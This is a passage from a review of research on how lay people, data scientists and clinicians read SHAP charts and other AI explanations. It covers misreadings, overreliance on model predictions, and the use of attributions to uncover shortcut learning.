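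People's ratings of their own understanding can rise without any gain in knowledge because giving a rating never exposes a mistake. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people lowered their estimates of how well they understood devices and natural phenomena, such as tides, once they had to explain them. The psychologists called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. One likely cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. A SHAP chart names the parts without showing how they interact, so it seems well suited to producing the illusion.

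### Lay readers

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people reading SHAP values. They trained a random forest to predict loan defaults from seven features and showed participants 16 applicants at a time in a spreadsheet. Red shading marked values that raised the predicted risk, and blue marked values that lowered it. Participants could hover over a cell to see by how much. They could also load other applicants, or enter an invented one and see the model's prediction.

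Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part by video call with a moderator. Another 107, all with at least an undergraduate degree, took part online by themselves. Both groups rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages.

| Stage | Moderated group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without SHAP values | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
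| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked participants to place an applicant's predicted risk in one of five ranges, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Someone guessing at random would get 1.86 right on average. The online group got 2.66 right and the moderated group 2.85, so participants who rated themselves above the middle of the scale got about one more question right than they would have by guessing.

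The test was fairly strict because a near miss counted as wrong. Participants' answers were about one range away from the model's prediction on average, compared with 1.7 ranges for guessing. No group took the test without seeing SHAP values, so the experiment can't show whether the values helped. Participants may have learned as much from seeing the predictions. The rise from 4.33 to 4.75 has a similar weakness, because participants had also spent more time with the data by then.

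The online group's ratings barely changed until people learned that they had got three out of eight questions right, and then the ratings fell. Writing an explanation and answering the questions did not alert most of them to how little they could predict. In the moderated group, where people spent longer on the writing, 48% lowered their rating at the writing stage.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared how well people predicted a model's output with and without explanations. It tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation on text and tabular data. LIME helped people predict the model's output on tabular data, but clear improvements were rare overall. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

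### Data scientists

Experts have trouble with these charts too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Five had SHAP charts, and the other six had charts of an additive model, which show the model's function for each feature directly.

The researchers had built four faults into the data. For instance, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the model's predictions jumped at 38. Four of the 11 participants questioned this jump. Only one noticed that the data listed federal employment under three different names. On average, participants spotted one of the four faults, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

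Some participants used the charts to explain away suspicious patterns. One compared average ages, found that they matched the SHAP chart, and concluded, "All's good!" But the averages and the chart came from the same faulty data, so their agreement was no evidence that the data were sound. Another participant admitted not fully understanding SHAP values, but reasoned that there must be a good reason such a popular tool displays them in log-odds.

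Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw manipulated charts, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least influential features appeared most influential. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they took some notice of the charts' content. But they were no less confident in the explanations themselves, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two thirds rated its readiness highly. One participant with a manipulated SHAP chart made up a story in which its features plausibly indicated a high income.

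More experienced data scientists were less likely to accept the nonsensical charts. This fits with a newer study, *From Curiosity to Caution*, for which Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists. They found that novices used interpretability methods out of curiosity, while experts were more concerned with efficiency and caution. Caution should reduce unjustified trust, but a cautious reader may still not know what a SHAP value means.

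### Reading contributions as advice

Those early studies established that readers overestimate their understanding. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, examined how particular mistakes arise. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card before but had no training in machine learning. A neural network had used six features to score an applicant called Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit. His score was 31, and a higher score meant a better chance of approval. Participants saw a SHAP chart of the score and had to answer four questions from it:

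- Which three features had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did the current value of a given feature contribute positively or negatively?
- If that value increased and nothing else changed, would the score go up or down?
- What could Alex change to get a score of 50?

Participants generally found the first two answers, which are in the chart. The last two are not in the chart because they concern inputs other than Alex's own, but participants rarely recognised this. Four of them used the sign and size of a feature's contribution to work out how changing the feature would affect the score, and three used the signs to decide what Alex should change. Five of the nine participants made at least one of these mistakes.

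One participant noted that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them." This reasoning works if increasing a feature always raises the model's score. But suppose Alex has many existing debts, which lower his score. Their contribution is also negative, so by the same reasoning he should borrow more.

Participants made comparable mistakes with other explanations of the same score. A counterfactual explanation listed the smallest changes that would give Alex a better score, and seven people assumed that the features on this list were also the most important for his current score. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) charts used curves to show how Alex's score would change as a single feature varied, and all nine participants used the shapes of these curves to rank the features by importance. A bank that replaced its SHAP charts with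 either of these would therefore still see misreadings, though different ones.

Xuan and colleagues next put all three explanations on a single dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions, but this did not reliably correct the mistakes. Participants often kept using the explanation they found most intuitive and treated any agreement with the others as confirmation. A chatbot that responded to each question with a suitable explanation did not solve the problem either, because it never told participants why their first interpretation was wrong. One participant looked at a ranking of the features for the whole model and was confused that it differed from the ranking for Alex.

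The paper's term for this is "leaky explanations". Readers don't need to know how a method works if they want only what the chart displays. If they want something else, they need that knowledge to see that the chart doesn't contain the answer, and without it they assume one.

Nine interviews cannot show how common the problem is, and the questions may have encouraged guessing by implying that an answer existed. A later online experiment removed that implication by offering "cannot tell from this explanation" as an option. Participants who had only a SHAP chart and a brief note about it chose that option for just 28.7% of the questions where it was correct.

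### Beliefs about causes

An explanation can also affect what readers believe about the world outside the model. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in two experiments with 364 people in total (*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*). They used counterfactual explanations, not attributions.

In the first experiment, 93 participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted to earn more. They considered nine factors, from having an advanced degree to owning an office plant. One group received no information about an AI system. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also received an explanation for each factor, for example that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

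For each factor, participants rated three things from 0 to 100: how far they expected people with that factor to earn more, how confident they were in that answer, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom adopt the factor to try to raise his salary. The recommendation served as a measure of their causal beliefs. People who received explanations gave stronger recommendations than those who saw only the prediction (p < 0.001), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they expected the factors to predict salary (p = 0.36). The explanations therefore seem to have made people more willing to recommend adopting a factor, such as buying an office plant, without making them think it was a better predictor of high pay.

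The recommendations did not change significantly for education or for working in the public or private sector, but people already rated these two factors highly as ways to earn more. The overall effect was fairly small, and it came from an invented AI system whose explanations presented every factor as favourable.

It is uncertain how far this applies to SHAP. Unlike a bar labelled with a number, a sentence beginning "If Tom had owned" sounds like advice. The interviews about Alex suggest that people still take advice from attributions, but those interviews were about what would change the model's score and did not measure beliefs about causes in the world.

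### Doctors and nurses

Clinicians can compare an explanation with what they know about a disease. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews in Germany with 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and one other specialist in internal medicine. A model had used seven blood measurements to predict one patient's risk of imminent heart failure decompensation (a sudden worsening of the condition). The interviewees saw a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactual explanations and a short rule for this prediction, each with a brief introduction.

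Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, and 14 said that it improved their understanding of the prediction. But Haas and colleagues were studying perceptions, so they did not ask questions with right or wrong answers. The interviews suggest that some participants liked the chart without fully understanding it. One cardiologist said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." The researchers recorded some misunderstanding or uncertainty about the SHAP chart in seven of the interviews.

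Ten participants said that the SHAP chart agreed with their clinical experience. It gave the most weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, and one cardiologist said that this "matches what I would have guessed at first glance." This comparison is a reasonable check, since a doctor might notice if a model relied on something absurd. But it had little chance of finding a problem here, because two cardiologists, each with more than 40 years of experience, had reviewed the case and its explanations for clinical plausibility before the interviews.

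Other comments went beyond what the chart shows. When asked what they learned from the explanation about the prediction's reliability or accuracy, nine participants responded favourably to SHAP. But SHAP values contain no information about how often the model is wrong, and they add up to the prediction whether or not it is correct. One cardiologist would also use the chart when deciding on medication doses, although a feature's contribution to a risk score doesn't measure a drug's effect.

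### What improves comprehension

Xuan and colleagues tested a remedy in their online experiment with 316 participants. Half saw SHAP charts and the other half saw ICE charts. Within each half, one group received only the chart and a brief note on what it communicates. A second group could also question a chatbot, which checked each question against a stored description of what the chart could support. When the chart did not contain the answer, the chatbot explained why. The third group had the full Explanation Navigator, which did the same and then supplied a different explanation that contained the answer.

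Participants with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. Everyone then took a test on two new applicants, without the chatbot. These are the average scores for the people who saw SHAP charts:

| Group | Questions the chart could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and brief note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that explained limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
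| Full Explanation Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% |

With ICE charts, the scores on unanswerable questions were 16.4%, 34.3% and 60.6%. Participants also did better on the questions the chart could answer, so these large gains did not come from answering "cannot tell" to everything. Being told where to find the missing information apparently helped them remember what the original chart lacked. Similarly, in research on correcting misconceptions, people revise a false belief more readily when the correction includes a replacement for it.

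Some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the study. The chatbot groups took about 16 minutes and the others about 10, and no group spent the extra minutes on an alternative such as a written guide. The extra time does not explain the difference between the two chatbots, whose users spent similar amounts of time. Participants were tested immediately afterwards, so the study does not show how long the lesson lasts. Even with the full system, they missed about a third of the limits they should have recognised.

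The paper's overall scores for SHAP also need correcting. It reports 49.3% for the chart alone and 76.0% for the full system, but weighting the scores above by the four answerable and six unanswerable questions gives 44.3% and 71.6%. The gain is nearly the same either way.

Participants' ratings did not match these results. People who used the full system did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand, although they were more than twice as good at recognising what a SHAP chart could not tell them. People whose chatbot explained only the limits of SHAP understood the explanation better than people who had no chatbot, but rated it as less detailed. A company that chose between these two versions by customer satisfaction would keep the one without a chatbot, which people misread more often.

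A much simpler intervention worked in Tešić and Hahn's second experiment, with 271 new participants. Half of them saw a warning note. For those who received explanations, it said that AI systems learn correlations, that the factors might not cause higher salaries, and that the explanations described only these correlations. With the note, this group's recommendations to Tom were significantly weaker (p = 0.01) and no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction. The note had its own page and appeared again before the questions, so a less prominent warning, such as a line of small print under a chart, might do much less.

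Chart design can help too. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists who saw charts of an additive model answered questions about them more accurately, and with less mental effort, than those who saw SHAP charts. They were also more sceptical of the model when the charts were manipulated. The two groups had different models as well as different charts, so the survey cannot separate their effects. At least with an additive model, the natural way to read the charts is correct.

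The evidence on training is more mixed. Kaur and colleagues gave every participant a tutorial on the charts, yet few could accurately describe what the charts displayed. By contrast, most of the clinicians who were confused by the SHAP chart's labels and units found it intuitive after a short spoken explanation. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners who used a tool that gave a different kind of explanation, the weight of evidence for one outcome over another. Most of them used it successfully, although they struggled with background concepts such as prior probabilities. The paper recommends that every interpretability tool include a well-designed tutorial, but an interview study cannot show how much a tutorial contributes.

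Adding text to a chart may also help readers. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik cites earlier research in which combining visual cues with written reasons made explanations easier to understand. He objects that Shapley charts usually leave the interpretation to the reader, even though experts find it difficult.

Researchers agree less about when to tell readers what a chart cannot show. Xuan and colleagues prefer to mention a limit only when a user's question makes it relevant, because a complete list would be hard to absorb and readers would have to work out which items mattered. Günther and colleagues would print instructions for interpreting the chart on an explanation card from the start, so that readers do not have to discover the limits themselves. Xuan and colleagues' chatbot has the stronger experimental support, but its users had to ask ten questions before the test, and a loan applicant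 who is sure she already understands her chart may not ask any.

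## Do attributions help people tell right decisions from wrong ones?

People can misunderstand a SHAP chart and still make better decisions with it. A loan officer who doesn't know what a SHAP value is might look into a missed payment because its bar is long, and find that a clerk recorded it by mistake. Another officer might understand the chart perfectly and decide no better than before. Researchers therefore can't establish whether attributions are useful by testing comprehension. They have to compare people's decisions with the facts of each case.

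Attributions probably help only modestly. Suppose a loan model gives two applicants, each with a low income and a missed payment, the same 70% chance of default and the same attribution chart. If the first would default and the second would repay, the bank would be right to refuse only the first, but the charts don't show which applicant that is. A loan officer can use the charts to tell them apart only by combining them with something else she knows or can find out.

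### Following the model when it is wrong

Overreliance is following a model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Measuring them requires cases with known answers, including some that the model gets wrong. Measuring what an explanation adds also requires people who see the prediction without the explanation.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%. The prediction alone accounted for 5.2 points of the 6-point gain, and the last 0.8 was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only step for comparison, the researchers might have credited explainable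 AI with the whole gain.

Average accuracy can also mislead. Suppose loan officers review 100 old applications for which the bank knows the right decision, and the model is right on 80.

| Correct decisions | Prediction alone | Prediction and chart | Always following the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (80 cases) | 64 | 72 | 80 |
| Model wrong (20 cases) | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| All 100 cases | 74 | 76 | 80 |

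With the chart, the officers get two more applications right overall, but they catch only 4 of the model's mistakes instead of 10. A study that reported only the bottom row would miss this and count the chart as a success. The chart makes the officers follow the model more often both when it is right and when it is wrong, and their average rises because the model is usually right. They would score even higher if they approved whatever the model approved without reading the applications.

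The gain also depends on the quality of the model. If the model is right in a share p of cases, a person's accuracy is

accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × w

where r is the share of correct decisions when the model is right and w is the share when it is wrong. The chart raises r from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers w from 0.5 to 0.2, so accuracy changes by 0.1p − 0.3(1 − p). This is positive only if p is above 0.75. At a branch where the model is right on 60% of applications, officers who behaved in the same way would fall from 68 correct decisions in 100 to 62.

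A better measure of whether people can tell good predictions from bad ones is how much more often they follow the model when it is right than when it is wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, this difference is r − (1 − w), and it doesn't depend on p. Without the chart, the officers follow 80% of right predictions and 50% of wrong ones, a difference of 30 points. With the chart, they follow 90% and 80%, and the difference shrinks to 10 points. A helpful chart might lead them to follow 90% of right predictions but only 30% of wrong ones. They would then get 86 applications right, more than the model alone, which researchers call complementary performance. There are other measures of how well people tell good predictions from bad ones. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, introduces a measure of appropriate reliance for clinicians who use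 a model to estimate the age of a fetus from images.

Many studies measure outcomes such as trust instead of whether people can tell right decisions from wrong ones. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that dermatologists trusted a system more, and were more confident in their diagnoses, when it explained its predictions. Such results indicate whether doctors will accept a system, but accepting more of its advice improves their diagnoses only if the additional advice they accept is mostly right.

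A study that measures accuracy may still not test for overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them agree with the advice more often would have improved their accuracy. Falsely telling them that the software never makes mistakes might have had the same effect.

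### The fraud-review audit

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of SHAP values and found that explanations raised reviewers' confidence but not their accuracy. The 37 participants reviewed cases from five datasets on health risks in pregnancy, two kinds of consumer credit, personal income and card fraud. The predictions came from either a logistic regression or LightGBM, a program for building ensembles of decision trees.

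For every case, participants saw the model's score, its rank among other scores and the raw data. In every condition except the control, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values, along with short sentences generated from those values, such as "Age value of 70 is high". In all conditions, they then chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. They also rated any explanation they saw as clear or confusing. The same people worked under different conditions, in random order and without knowing which version of SHAP they were seeing.

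The eight versions differed in what replaced an absent feature. The table gives odds ratios from a statistical model that adjusts for case difficulty and reviewer experience, among other things. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference from the control condition for accuracy and confidence, but for clarity it means the explanation was as clear as the average one.

| Replacement for an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
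|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in a set range, all equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from another case (interventional SHAP) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each value from a different case | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values that fit the known features (conditional SHAP) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from an altered case with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
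| Values from cases with a chosen range of predictions | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the odds ratios for accuracy differs reliably from 1. For a reviewer who is right 75% of the time without an explanation (odds of 3 to 1), the highest ratio, 1.19, would raise accuracy to 78%, and the lowest, 0.76, would reduce it to 70%. Judging by the standard error of the 1.19 estimate, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.8 and 1.7, which would put the reviewer's accuracy between 71% and 84%. The experiment therefore found no reliable benefit, but it was too small to rule out a useful one or a moderate harm.

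The abstract states that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", but "consistently" is too strong. All eight ratios are above 1, ranging from 1.02 to 1.58. A reviewer who felt strongly confident in 30% of cases would do so in about 40% with conditional SHAP, and in barely more than 30% with the version that draws any value from a range. In the body of the paper, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues single out three versions with substantial effects: conditional SHAP, the version with altered cases and the version with averages. Judging by the standard errors, the effect is borderline for the ratio of 1.30, and there is no clear effect for the other four. Nothing in the results suggests that explanations made people more cautious.

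The two versions of SHAP that raised confidence most, conditional SHAP and the version with altered cases, were also the least accurately computed. Fraud systems have to respond within milliseconds, so the participants saw SHAP values estimated by a neural network rather than computed in full. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared these estimates with a slower, more precise calculation. Both methods named the same top feature 90% of the time for the version that uses zeros, but only 63% of the time for conditional SHAP and 53% for the version with altered cases. The longest bar in those two charts therefore often belonged to the wrong feature, even by the chart's own definition, and the reviewers evidently had no way to notice. The link between confidence and inaccuracy may be a coincidence, since the study compared only eight versions, and the version with averages raised confidence nearly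 as much with 83% agreement.

The experiment also tested the automated measures that researchers use to compare explanations. A deletion test removes features in order of their attributions and records how quickly the model becomes uncertain, and an insertion test adds them back. Other measures capture how concentrated the credit is on a few features, or how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly. None of these measures predicted higher clarity or confidence. The version that uses zeros did best on the deletion test, but participants found it the most confusing. They also found the version with a chosen range of predictions confusing, although it did best on the insertion test and concentrated credit on the fewest features.

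Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that such measures can't replace tests with users, which seems right. The measures may still serve their intended purpose. A deletion test is meant to assess faithfulness, and a faithful description of a complicated model may well be confusing. Higher confidence among users also isn't a sign of a good explanation when their accuracy stays the same.

The paper warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. Its evidence is indirect. It doesn't report the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong predictions, so it can't show whether a chart made anyone more likely to accept a wrong score. Reviewers were much less accurate on cases where the model's score was further from the truth (an odds ratio of 0.19). They may have been following bad scores, but cases that are hard for a model are often hard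 for people too.

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and only one of the five datasets concerned fraud. But most participants already knew about Shapley values, so the added confidence was not just a beginner's reaction. The professionals worked faster than the others but were no more accurate. Five of the paper's seven authors work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and owns the fraud data. Feedzai would presumably prefer explanations that help its customers, so its commercial interest does not explain the result. The authors have published the records of all the reviews. They consider their findings consistent with earlier research on complementary performance, including 2021 papers by Bansal et al. and Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al.

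### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, separate right predictions from wrong ones. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide from photographs whether each of 12 moles was a melanoma or a harmless nevus. The model was right about 10 of the 12. Everyone saw its predictions and how confident it was in each. One group saw nothing else, and each of the other three also saw either a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. Only the heat map is a feature attribution.

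The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed when they had this help.

| Help from the model | All images | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

These real data show the same pattern as the example of the invented loan officers. The written explanations produced the highest average accuracy, but they also reduced accuracy the most when the model was wrong. Their average was high because the model made five right predictions for every wrong one. If the model had been right only half the time and people had reacted in the same way, the written explanations would have lowered accuracy by about 4 points and the prediction alone by about 3.

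None of the explanations helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. When people saw the heat map as well as the prediction, they followed right predictions 0.9 points more often and wrong ones 0.7 points more often, so the gap between the two grew by only 0.2 points. The gap shrank by 0.1 points with similar images and by 1.7 with written explanations. The heat map seems to have made almost no difference, since most of the overreliance came from the prediction itself.

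Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but the written explanations lowered accuracy on the model's mistakes significantly more than the prediction alone did (p = 0.035). Overall, participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, below the 83.3% they could have reached by always agreeing with the model.

One of the model's mistakes suggests how the written explanations misled people. The model classified an irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma. When asked to explain that prediction, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and the mole did look somewhat uneven. Dermatologists know that harmless moles can look like that, but most lay people don't.

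Participants also judged the quality of explanations poorly. Three dermatologists had rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the model was right, written explanations had the most noticeable advantage over heat maps among the explanations that the dermatologists considered poor. When the model was wrong, the confidence of people with written explanations matched their accuracy less well. Earlier research cited by Chromik suggests that adding sentences to a SHAP chart may make it easier to understand, but these results are a reason to check whether the sentences also make people more willing to accept a mistake.

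### Doctors diagnosing skin diseases

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary-care doctors the harder task of listing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. The model was right about 79% of the time. The doctors' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases without the model, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 points when they had its help. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors are resilient to the model's errors.

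The small effect on doctors may reflect the difficulty of their task as much as their judgment. Doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the model's different wrong diagnosis has followed the model without becoming less accurate. In the mole task there are only two answers, so anyone who switches to the model's wrong answer gives up a right one.

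Xu and colleagues note that the two tasks are not directly comparable, so they also gave the harder one to 320 medical students. The students relied on the model more than the doctors did, which is better evidence that experience protects people. Their measure is imperfect, though. It counts participants as deferential if they gave correct answers only when the model was right. A doctor who ignored the model could easily meet that definition, because each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions. If the images the model got wrong were no harder than the rest, a doctor who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 70% to 80% chance of getting all of them wrong.

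The same problem affects the finding that deferential people start out less skilled. Lay participants who counted as deferential had an initial accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others. Less accurate people are more likely to be wrong about both images that the model gets wrong, so some difference would appear even if nobody deferred to the model.

The doctors' independence from the model also made them less accurate. With the model's help, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, compared with 79% for the model alone. Their list of three diagnoses included the correct disease about 60% of the time, so many of them probably entered the model's suggestion second or third. That may be sensible caution in a doctor who has seen only a photograph, but on this task it was mostly underreliance.

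The study did not show that the explanations made the doctors' diagnoses more accurate. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the version published in *Nature Medicine*, Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) repeats the claim. In the preprint, accuracy rose most with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least with the written explanation (17.7 points), but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268).

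Heat maps and written explanations both made doctors significantly more confident, while the prediction alone did not. For heat maps, this resembles the result of the fraud-review audit. For written explanations, some of the extra confidence was deserved, because doctors' confidence tracked their accuracy much better than it did without the model (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08). This is a benefit even if their first diagnoses are no better, because doctors whose confidence tracks their accuracy know better when to ask for a second opinion.

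### Studies in which explanations helped

Some experiments find that explanations improve decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with a model's predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas detected and the share of harmless cases recognised as harmless.

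This study is good evidence because it isolates the effect of the explanation and its participants were specialists. The effect was small and uneven, with 34 dermatologists improving, 22 staying the same and 20 getting worse. We can't tell from the average gain of 2.8 points whether the dermatologists caught more of the model's mistakes or just followed its correct predictions more often.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a randomised trial from *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each examined 50 CT scans of the head for bleeding. They worked without a model, with a model's predictions alone, and with its predictions plus annotations on the scan. The model was right in 80% of cases. When it was right and the scan was annotated, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high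 as without a model.

That ratio compares annotated advice with no advice, so it includes the benefit of the prediction and does not isolate what the annotations added. It also covers only correct advice. Yesil reports a comparison of annotated and plain predictions for usefulness, which clinicians rated slightly higher for the annotated ones (p = 0.0029). This supports using annotations, but usefulness ratings have the same weakness as trust ratings.

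Clinicians in the trial lost more accuracy by rejecting the model's correct advice than by accepting its mistakes, so overreliance is not the only danger. This may be partly because they had more chances to reject correct advice. If a model is right on 80% of 50 scans, a clinician can wrongly reject its advice 40 times but wrongly accept it only 10 times. A clinician who rejected 10% of the correct advice and accepted 30% of the mistakes would make four errors by rejecting advice and three by accepting it, even though she was three times as likely to err when the model was wrong. A hospital might still reduce total errors most by persuading its doctors to trust such a model more.

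### Checking an explanation against the case

Annotations on a brain scan are easier to check than SHAP values. If the model marks a spot where it has detected bleeding, the radiologist can look there and judge for herself whether there is blood. She doesn't need to know how the model works or trust its reasoning, because the evidence is in the scan and she is trained to read it. However, the annotations did not make clinicians significantly faster than working without a model, which Yesil attributes to the work of verifying what the software had marked.

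Whether someone can check an explanation depends partly on what they already know. Dermatologists look for asymmetry, irregular borders, several colours and a diameter larger than a pencil eraser, so an explanation in those terms gives them specific things to verify. The lay people in the mole experiment read similar terms and were misled. According to Xu and colleagues, lay people use the explanation to form a belief, while doctors use it to test a belief they already have.

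For that reason, they recommend asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. Their evidence is suggestive at best. When the model's output came first, the share of deferential participants rose by 19 percentage points among doctors given written explanations. It rose by 8.4 points among lay people, but that increase was not significant after adjustment for other factors. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy in either group. Still, committing first takes little effort and gives doctors a diagnosis of their own to compare with the explanation.

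A loan officer reading a SHAP chart can verify that the applicant has a low income and missed a payment, but not that the low income should add 21.25 points to the risk, because nothing in the application corresponds to that number. The chart is most useful for showing her which entries to verify first, especially when there are dozens. If she discovers that the missed payment was a clerical error, she can correct it and run the model again.

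This may also explain why the fraud reviewers did no better with SHAP values. They could look up every raw value next to the chart, but the model had already used those values, so they gave no new evidence about whether a payment was fraudulent. An analyst who can phone the cardholder can get new evidence. If the chart highlights a purchase abroad, she can ask whether the cardholder was travelling.

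## Can attributions show that a model is unsound?

A loan officer reads an attribution to decide one case, while a developer or auditor may read hundreds to decide whether the bank should use the model at all. Developers and auditors can also compare cases, or alter an input and run the model again. Researchers working this way have found serious faults in models that looked accurate. However, finding nothing suspicious in the attributions is much weaker evidence that the model is sound.

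### Faults that researchers found with attributions

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but has no real connection with the task, like the patient ID numbers that Ribeiro and colleagues warned about. Relying on a shortcut is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut in a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. They compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier, both of which recognised horses well. They made heat maps using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's output back through the model and divides it among the pixels. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's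 highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older classifier's prediction weakened considerably, but the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) examined networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many developers had taken X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and all other X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on data collected this way, and the networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.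 Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body.

The researchers then swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose in the image that received the marker more common in positive images and fell in the image that received the other marker. The change was significantly larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

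The poor results at other hospitals had already shown that the networks were unreliable. The heat maps raised a specific suspicion, which the swap confirmed. Heat maps can also help when a shortcut works at other hospitals too, since testing there can miss it. In this study, for example, patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets.

Attributions can also suggest why a model makes particular mistakes. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained a language model to detect toxic comments on news sites and tested it on 4,000 comments. The model classified about 94% of them correctly, but labeling every comment non-toxic would have been correct for about 92%. Of the 314 comments that the model flagged, 118 were not toxic. Dhara and Sheth computed SHAP values for some of these false alarms and found that a single word, such as a swear word or a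 political term, sometimes accounted for most of the score.

This is a useful lead for a developer, but it is weaker evidence than the horse or X-ray experiments. Dhara and Sheth selected a few examples to illustrate each kind of error, so we can't tell from the study how many of the 118 false alarms came from trigger words. They also didn't report removing the words to see whether the model's prediction changed.

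*UNMASK* (2026) describes how to test such a suspicion on existing data by comparing how often the model flags non-toxic comments with and without the suspected word. If it flags 30% of those with the word and 3% of those without it, it probably relies on the word or on something that tends to accompany it. *UNMASK* uses this comparison as a screening step before testing altered versions of the texts.

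### Does the heat map depend on what the model learned?

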